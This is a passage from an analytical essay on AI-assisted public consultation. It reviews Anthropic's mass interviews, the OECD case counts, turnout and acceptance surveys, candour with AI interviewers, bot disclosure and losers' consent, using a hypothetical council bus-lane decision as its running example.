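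Harmonica's makers say that LLMs can synthesise thousands of responses in real time, but they give no turnout figures. In *Looking back at 2025*, Artem and Harry report launching a paid version after more than a year of public testing and say that money is running short.

In December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with an account on its chatbot, Claude, to an interview about what they wanted and feared from AI. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 80,508 people from 159 countries took part over one week, in 70 languages. An earlier trial, described in Anthropic's *Societal Impacts*, involved 1,250 professionals.

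Anthropic describes three stages. Researchers set the goals, and Claude drafts an interview guide for them to revise. Claude then interviews each person, asking the planned questions and adapting its follow-ups to the answers, but it doesn't argue with anyone. Finally, it analyses the transcripts with the researchers, picking out themes and quotations. Participants couldn't reply to one another, although Anthropic later published a selection of quotations for anyone to browse.

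The follow-up questions seem to have drawn out answers that a fixed questionnaire would have missed. Many people began by saying they wanted to be more productive. When the interviewer asked what that would make possible for them, they talked about leaving work on time or cooking with their mother.

But a follow-up can also suggest what a good answer looks like. Asking someone what hope lies behind a wish for faster email implies that the wish wasn't the real answer. The software then sorted each person's main wish into a single category, so the published ranking of what people want from AI depends partly on how hard the interviewer probed. Anthropic could test this by giving a random group the same opening questions without follow-ups. The participants were volunteers who already used Claude, and they were talking to Claude about AI, so their answers are a poor guide to the general public's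 views.

### What governments use AI for

The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* is the broadest review of public projects, examining 50 cases from 22 countries. A 2026 policy brief by Bertelsmann Stiftung with the same title gives the number of cases for each type of use.

| What the AI does | Cases |
|---|---|
| Groups and summarises what people wrote ("sense-making") | 15 |
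| Answers questions about an issue or how to take part | 9 |
| Translates | 8 |
| Helps to run live discussions | 4 |
| Simulates the effects of a policy | 3 |
| Filters spam and abuse | 3 |
| Transcribes speech or reads text aloud | 3 |
| Structures a whole online platform, as on Polis | 3 |
| Drafts information material | 2 |

None of the nine types is an AI system that argues with participants, and none of the projects the OECD describes uses one. The researchers found their cases through desk research and warn that the counts don't represent all uses of AI in participation. A council somewhere may therefore have tried such a system, but the practice is not yet common enough to have its own category.

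The nearest thing to an exception is a 2019 consultation on self-driving vehicles in the Swiss city of Lugano. The city used a tool from IBM's Project Debater, a research programme known for building a machine that debates people, but used it to collect and analyse residents' statements rather than to debate with them. The OECD chapter *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking* reports that the tool processed about 2,500 statements.

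In AI-assisted discussions, people still do the arguing. Chile's Senate brought 514 citizens together online for three days in 2021 to discuss pensions and healthcare, using the Stanford platform that Fishkin and colleagues tested.

Governments may prefer sense-making because the savings are easy to see. The British government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and one that draws 30,000 responses takes 25 analysts three months. With a 37-hour working week, that is about 24 minutes per response. The government's AI team has built a tool called Consult to find the themes in responses, and expects it to save £20 million and 75,000 hours a year if every consultation uses it. In tests on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, the tool sped up the analysts' work and reduced reviewer bias, but it struggled to identify themes missing from its own list, a kind of mistake that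 would lose Denise's junction.

Public bodies also risk embarrassment. New York City launched a chatbot in 2023 to answer questions about business, housing and workers' rights. It reportedly told landlords that they could refuse tenants with housing vouchers, and employers that they could take a cut of workers' tips. Both are illegal there. Gordon (2026) recounts in *Governments Can Use AI to Repair Public Trust* that the chatbot has since been taken down. An AI system that argues with people would make many more claims per conversation than an information service does, and all of them would carry the council's name. This may be part of why public bodies have avoided the idea, though nobody seems to have asked them why.

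### How much of the capacity anyone has used

In theory, 10,000 people can each have a ten-minute conversation at the same time, but real projects fall far short of this. The average number of people taking part at once is the total hours of conversation divided by the hours the project was open.

| | Participants | Time open | Average number at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical case | 10,000 | 10 minutes | 10,000 |
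| Anthropic's interviews | 80,508 | 1 week | about 80 |
| We the People | 2,409 | just over 5 weeks | about 3 |

The figure for Anthropic assumes ten-minute interviews; at twenty minutes each, it would be 160. Both projects must have had busier and quieter hours. Even so, the software never limited We the People, which spread 2,700 hours of participation over more than 800 hours.

Human staff could have run We the People without AI, at least in terms of hours. In groups of eight, 2,700 hours of participation would fill about 340 one-hour meetings, which ten facilitators could lead in five weeks at one a day each. Reading all 1.6 million words once would take 111 hours, or a working week for three people. Analysing them would take much longer, judging by the British figures, but would still be an ordinary job for a polling firm. The software's advantage was letting participants come and go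 as they liked and still respond to people they had never met.

Anthropic's project, which consisted entirely of interviews, is the clearest case so far of a consultation that organisers could not have held without AI. If its participants wrote 300 words each, one person would need about 1,700 hours, most of a working year, to read the transcripts, and would have to know 70 languages. Recruiting and training human interviewers for all those languages within the same week would be close to impossible.

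Tools that don't hold conversations have also reached large numbers of people. A national consultation in Finland drew over 18,000 people to Polis in 2024, more than seven times as many as took part in We the People. However, participants mostly voted on short statements.

Each participant in We the People spent about an hour on it, but about seven months passed between the first answers and the declaration. Some of that delay was probably deliberate, since the organisers were working towards the country's 250th birthday in July 2026. A council with a decision to make would move faster, but it would still need time to recruit people, check the statements and hold the vote.

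### Whether it changed anything

None of these three organisers names a decision that the conversations changed. We the People produced a declaration, which the American Philosophical Society agreed to display in Philadelphia, but no legislature had promised to act on it. Anthropic says that what it learns from interviews helps shape how it builds Claude, but doesn't name a particular change. Harmonica's makers list uses, such as allocating funds, but no outcomes.

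A 2024 consultation in Cambridge, England, came closer, because residents' comments fed into a document with practical consequences. The city asked residents of its northern neighbourhoods for comments on a design code, a set of rules for how an area may develop. It drafted five principles from the replies and asked residents to criticise them. An AI tool helped to analyse the comments, and council staff estimated that it halved the time this took. But residents wrote their comments on a website and never talked to an AI system, and staff with more time could have drawn up the same principles by hand.

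The link between public consultation and government decisions was weak before AI. In OECD surveys, fewer than one in three people expect their government to adopt an opinion expressed in a public consultation. The OECD attributes the problem partly to a lack of political will, and its literature review concludes that AI tools can't fix it. Eric Gordon has spent nearly two decades designing public meetings for local governments. In his experience, officials bring residents together and record their views but rarely use them. He thinks politicians benefit from being seen to consult the public but gain little from studying the answers.

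If Gordon is right, cheaper conversations could make things worse, because a council that can hear from 10,000 people for a few thousand dollars may do it more often and read the results less carefully. It would help if the council committed beforehand to a specific response. For instance, it could promise that officers will investigate any factual claim that changes the case for the lane, such as by timing the buses at the bridge, and publish what they find.

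### The comparison nobody made

These projects show a council that the software works and that people will use it. Paid participants completed three rounds over five weeks, tens of thousands of a company's customers sat for an interview within a week, and most participants in We the People were pleased with it. The reported figures don't measure whether anybody reasoned better, or what the same people would have thought after spending an hour on something else.

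Jigsaw could have cheaply tested whether the conversation itself made people feel heard by randomly assigning about 210 of its recruits to an ordinary hour-long opinion survey on freedom and equality instead. It would have asked them before and after the survey whether they felt heard. A comparison of that size would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference if 58% of the survey group felt heard at the end, against 68% of the rest. If the rise had been much smaller in the survey group, most of the rise among the others could be attributed to the conversation.

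Reasoning is harder to measure, but the project has the data to do it. Researchers could score participants' early and late answers with the index that Li and colleagues used, to see whether people came to justify their views more fully or address more counterarguments. They would need to give half the participants the prompts in reverse order, because some questions invite longer reasons than others. To learn whether an opponent helps, they would also have to run a version in which the software argues with participants, which none of these organisers has tried with the public.

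## Surveys and acceptance studies: who would take part and trust the result

Some people invited to a council consultation would ignore it after reading that an AI system runs it. Others might take part and then refuse to accept a result that went against them. Either reaction would badly damage a process whose main advantage is the number of people it can include.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 Germans, whom the polling company Ipsos recruited to match the adult population by age, gender, region and education. Each person read six short descriptions of tasks in an online deliberation, drawn at random from a set of twelve. Three gave the task to AI and three to people. For example, some respondents read that AI tools "can summarize contributions", while others read the same about human moderators. After each description, respondents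 rated their interest in taking part and answered five questions about the quality they expected, such as whether they trusted the process.

| | People do the task | AI does the task |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to take part | 47.4% | 40.0% |
| Expect good deliberation | 56.9% | 47.5% |

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this gap the "AI penalty". It is modest, at about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale for both questions. Respondents were especially hesitant about AI that summarises arguments or aggregates opinions. Researchers think AI is best suited to this work, and any synthesis depends on it. Respondents minded AI fact-checkers no more than human ones. Only one of the twelve tasks involved AI presenting opposing arguments, so the average is better evidence of attitudes towards AI that supports a deliberation than towards AI that argues with participants.

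The survey also asked people who had shown no interest at least once to explain why. Of these 761 people, 45% mentioned distrust or fear of AI and 13% said they preferred dealing with humans. (An OpenAI model sorted the answers.)

### The people who stay away

Learning that AI was involved reduced interest more among people who saw AI as a risk to society, and less among those who saw benefits in it, used it often, or thought it could have something like a personality. Views on technology in general made no difference. Based on the published coefficients, interest would fall by about 0.47 points for someone one standard deviation more worried about AI than average, and by about 0.13 points for someone one standard deviation less worried.

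Jungherr and Rauchfleisch infer a new "deliberative divide". Public consultations already miss people who aren't interested in politics, and AI might also drive away people who distrust it. They argue that this divide cuts across education and social class. The evidence for this is thin, because their main analysis tested whether education and income affected overall willingness to take part, not whether they affected how much AI reduced it. People who never use AI at work may well also have less schooling on average.

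Even with plenty of participants, the council would have a problem if the people who stayed away held different views about the lane. Suppose half the town is wary of AI, and 40% of the wary residents support the lane, compared with 60% of the rest, so the town is evenly split. If wary residents take part only two-thirds as often as the others, support among participants comes out at 52%. The council could correct the percentage by asking participants how they feel about AI and giving the wary ones more weight, but it still wouldn't learn what the absent residents would have said about their street.

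An unbalanced turnout can also make the result seem less legitimate to people who only hear about it. Micha Germann, a political scientist at the University of Bath, ran a survey experiment with 1,308 people on mini-publics, which are small groups of randomly chosen people like those used in citizens' assemblies. Involving a mini-public could make a decision seem considerably more legitimate, but even minor biases in its membership weakened that benefit.

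### Would they really refuse?

The closest thing to a replication is Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's 2026 experiment on campaign outreach in Britain and the United States. Respondents were about as willing to take part with a chatbot as with a human (a difference of 0.02 points in the United States and −0.03 in Britain, on a seven-point scale). But they rated the chatbot more than half a point less acceptable, and their opinion of the organisation behind it was lower by about as much.

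The results may differ partly because each of these respondents read a single description, while the Germans read about AI and humans in turn, which invites comparison. A campaign also differs from a deliberation, so the German finding on willingness still needs to be tested elsewhere. If the newer result is the better guide, residents would take part but think less of the council for using AI.

Two British results favour a chatbot over a human. When the campaign openly aimed to persuade people rather than inform them, interest fell by about 0.43 points with a human persuader but only about 0.03 with a chatbot. The more people said they avoided political conversations, the better they responded to the chatbot relative to the human. Someone one standard deviation more avoidant than average would be about 0.2 points keener on the chatbot. These are the residents least likely to speak at a public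 meeting, so AI may attract some of them while it repels others. The pattern among Americans was similar but too weak to rule out chance.

Actual behaviour is better evidence than stated interest, but there is little data on it. OpenResearch's *Can AI Help Surveys Keep Up with How People Work Today?* (2026) describes a pilot in which a follow-up survey offered people an optional chatbot conversation about stress. About 79% accepted. However, they were already participants in a study of unconditional cash payments, so they had more reason to trust the researchers than most residents have to trust a council.

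### What people tell a machine

Residents who take part might be more frank with software than with a council officer. For example, a shopkeeper who tells the officer she wants to keep parking for her customers might admit to a chatbot that she parks outside her shop all day herself.

Most of the evidence is about how comfortable people feel with an AI interviewer. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), an AI interviewer asked about personal finances, crime and violence, and most respondents felt at least as comfortable with it as they would with a human. But nobody in the first round of the survey and only six people in the second said they were more comfortable with the AI. The review *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025) recommends AI interviewers for topics such as money and sexuality, where people may give a human the answer that makes them look good. To find out whether people are more honest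 with a machine, researchers would need to check answers against records, or at least compare how many people admit something embarrassing to each kind of interviewer.

Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, randomly assigned 41 university students to chat with either a human or an AI interviewer about times they had needed help with their studies, including times they hadn't asked for it. The two kinds of interview took about the same time, but the AI asked more than twice as many questions and the students wrote about 65% more text in total. Raters found no detectable difference in how specific the answers were, though with so few students, a sizeable difference could have gone undetected.

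Guven and colleagues didn't measure candour, but they counted skipped questions. Students skipped 22 times with the AI and never with the human interviewers, who would have had about ten skips at the same rate. People may find it easier to refuse a machine, in which case they sometimes answer a human reluctantly or make up an answer to be polite. Alternatively, the AI may have asked more questions that weren't worth answering, and a few impatient students could account for all the skips. The technology can be irritating. On the first day the AI repeated questions and, in one interview, produced long irrelevant passages, so the researchers discarded that day's four AI interviews and revised the system.

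People who want something from an interview may perform for a machine too. Melancon (2026), in *Companies are screening job candidates with AI. Does it work?*, reports research finding that AI interviews change how job applicants behave and that the AI can't detect when they exaggerate. A resident with money at stake is more like a job applicant than a student. Denise could claim that half her trade is in cement, and the software couldn't check.

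### Approving the software's version

Software can also introduce errors when it restates what people have told it. In *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2026) had 1,800 people answer a web survey in which chatbots asked them to elaborate and sorted their answers into categories during the conversation. The follow-up questions drew out more detailed and informative answers, but people liked the survey slightly less. The chatbots sorted the answers moderately well, though they put slightly too many into categories where they didn't belong, because respondents tended to agree with the chatbot's reading, a habit survey researchers call acquiescence.

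The effect was slight, but the parallel process depends on people resisting it. The council treats each paragraph as the resident's own view because the resident approved it. If people approve paragraphs that are only roughly right, the council will mistake the software's errors for public opinion. If the drafts consistently made people sound more moderate, the town would appear closer to agreement than it is. Denise corrected hers, but after twenty minutes of typing, many people would approve the draft without correcting it.

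A council could estimate what share of mistakes residents catch by using a technique programmers use to estimate how many bugs remain in their code. It would tell everyone that some drafts contain deliberate mistakes, plant one mistake in each of 300 of the 3,000 paragraphs, and later correct any that residents missed. If residents corrected 180 of the 300, they would be catching about 60%. If they also corrected 180 of the software's own mistakes in the other 2,700 paragraphs, those paragraphs probably had about 300 to begin with, and about 120 remain. The estimate holds only if the planted mistakes are about as hard to spot as the real ones. The warning itself would also make people read more carefully, which is good.

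It would also help if residents wrote their main point in one sentence before seeing the draft. They and an auditor could then compare the draft with that sentence.

### Saying that it is a bot

An organiser who left out the word "AI" in case it put people off would be deceiving residents about what they were talking to, and the omission may not even help once a discussion has begun.

In two experiments with their argument-adding bot, Vuk and colleagues directly tested the effect of disclosing that it was an AI. Groups of four or five people spent ten minutes discussing whether to use AI in healthcare. After two, five and eight minutes, the bot compared the conversation with a list of arguments that the researchers had drawn from a survey of 66 experts, and added one that nobody had mentioned. In the second experiment, with 2,611 people, groups without the bot raised an average of 15.4 different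 arguments, compared with 17.4 when the bot was called "Alex (Moderator)" and 16.6 when it was called "Alex (AI Moderator)". Both increases were statistically significant, but the difference between the two labels was not.

However, people in groups with either moderator bot rated the discussion as less representative of the range of views, by about 0.19 standard deviations. They also felt they had less opportunity to take part, although the bot had no measurable effect on how evenly people contributed. The first experiment found no drop in how much opportunity people felt they had. Since the ratings fell about as much without the AI label as with it, labelling the bot as AI doesn't seem to have caused the drop. Perhaps people feel that somebody is steering the conversation when they see an argument that no one in the group holds, or perhaps three interruptions in ten minutes are too many.

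In the conspiracy debates that Ballot and colleagues ran, people who knew they were arguing with an AI felt more threatened. That chatbot was meant to change one person's mind, whereas Vuk and colleagues' bot only made a suggestion to a group. An AI that argues with Denise is closer to the first case. The council should still tell her that it is an AI, but it shouldn't assume that telling her will have no effect.

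### Accepting a decision one opposed

Political scientists use the term "losers' consent" for people's willingness to accept a decision as legitimate when they didn't get what they wanted. If the council builds the bus lane, it needs Denise, who would be on the losing side, to accept the decision as legitimate.

Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, built a system meant to earn participants' trust in the result. An AI interviewer talks aloud with each participant for 45 minutes about their life and their experience of an issue. Software then predicts how far each person supports a proposal and places everyone on a chart, with support on the horizontal axis and the relevance of their experience on the vertical. Participants vote on the proposal, see where the software has placed them, and can object if it is wrong. Before going further, they must open the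 profiles of three people with different positions. Each profile has a short life story, excerpts from the interview, and recordings of the person's voice. The last screen gives the decision, the majority vote and a brief justification.

The researchers tested it with 181 online workers on minimum wages, the use of race and gender in hiring, and whether employers should favour domestic workers. They randomly varied whether people did the interview and whether they saw the chart and profiles. All participants faced decisions that went against their stated preferences. People who had explored the chart and profiles considered the process more legitimate, trusted it more and felt they understood others better. They also saw other participants as more rational and more worthy of respect. But they were not consistently more curious about the others or more willing to engage with them, and hearing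 different views sometimes made the divisions more obvious.

Each of the four groups had only about 45 people, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. Losing the vote also did participants no harm, since no real wage or job depended on it. A shopkeeper would find it harder to respect a neighbour whose vote removed the parking outside the shop than a stranger who favours a higher minimum wage.

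Still, the benefits came from people hearing from each other, which doesn't happen in a purely private process. To offer something similar, the council would have to let Denise hear the nurse describe her journey home, show Denise what happened to her point about the junction, and explain why the lane won anyway. That would also partly provide the mutual justification that theorists of reciprocity ask for.

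Letting residents hear the recordings conflicts with the privacy that might make people frank. Fulay and colleagues hid their participants' identities behind pseudonyms, but in a town of 40,000 everyone would recognise Denise, who owns the hardware shop, from her job and her voice. If she knows beforehand that her neighbours may hear the recording, she won't mention whose car is outside. The council could keep the session private and ask her afterwards which passages, if any, it may share. Residents would then hear a more flattering selection than the council does, which seems a fair trade-off.

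The council would also have to take the result seriously. *Scaling Up?* (Germann, Marien and Muradova, 2022) points out that earlier research on mini-publics overlooked the damage a government might do by asking for recommendations and then not following them.

### Reluctant beforehand, satisfied afterwards

People who have taken part in deliberations with AI tend to like them. Most participants in We the People felt represented. According to *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, people who used the Habermas Machine usually felt they had influenced the outcome and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) reports that more than 30,000 people have deliberated with one another on Stanford's automated platform, and that an early comparison found participants about as satisfied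 as people who met in person.

This is consistent with the German survey. Suppose a council invites 1,000 people and everyone who is willing takes part. The German figures imply that 474 would come if humans ran the process and 400 if AI did. If nine in ten participants enjoy it, satisfaction is 90% in both versions, but the AI version's figure leaves out the 74 people whom AI put off. Paying participants hides the problem further, because someone who dislikes the idea of AI may still take part for an hour for the money.

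The Germans were judging something they had read only a sentence or two about, and Jungherr and Rauchfleisch accept that trying it might make people more favourable. An experiment in Finland that Gelauff and colleagues describe gives this some support. It randomly assigned people to deliberate in person, by video with a human moderator, or on the Stanford platform without one, and their opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three. Once people are in the discussion, the automation may matter much less than they would have guessed. But that helps only if they join, and the satisfaction figures a council might quote to sceptics leave out the people who were too sceptical to take part.

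Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest sending real invitations to find out how many people stay away. The council could randomly assign residents to receive one of two letters, differing only in whether they offer a conversation with an AI system or with a trained interviewer. If 10% of residents accept the conversation with an interviewer and AI deters the same proportion as in the German survey, about 8.4% would accept the conversation with AI. The council would need to send about 5,400 letters of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, which is feasible in a town of 40,000. It would have to provide the interviewers it had promised, but it should probably offer them anyway to residents who don't want to talk to software. If 300 of the 3,000 participants asked for an interviewer, twenty-minute conversations would take 100 hours of staff time.
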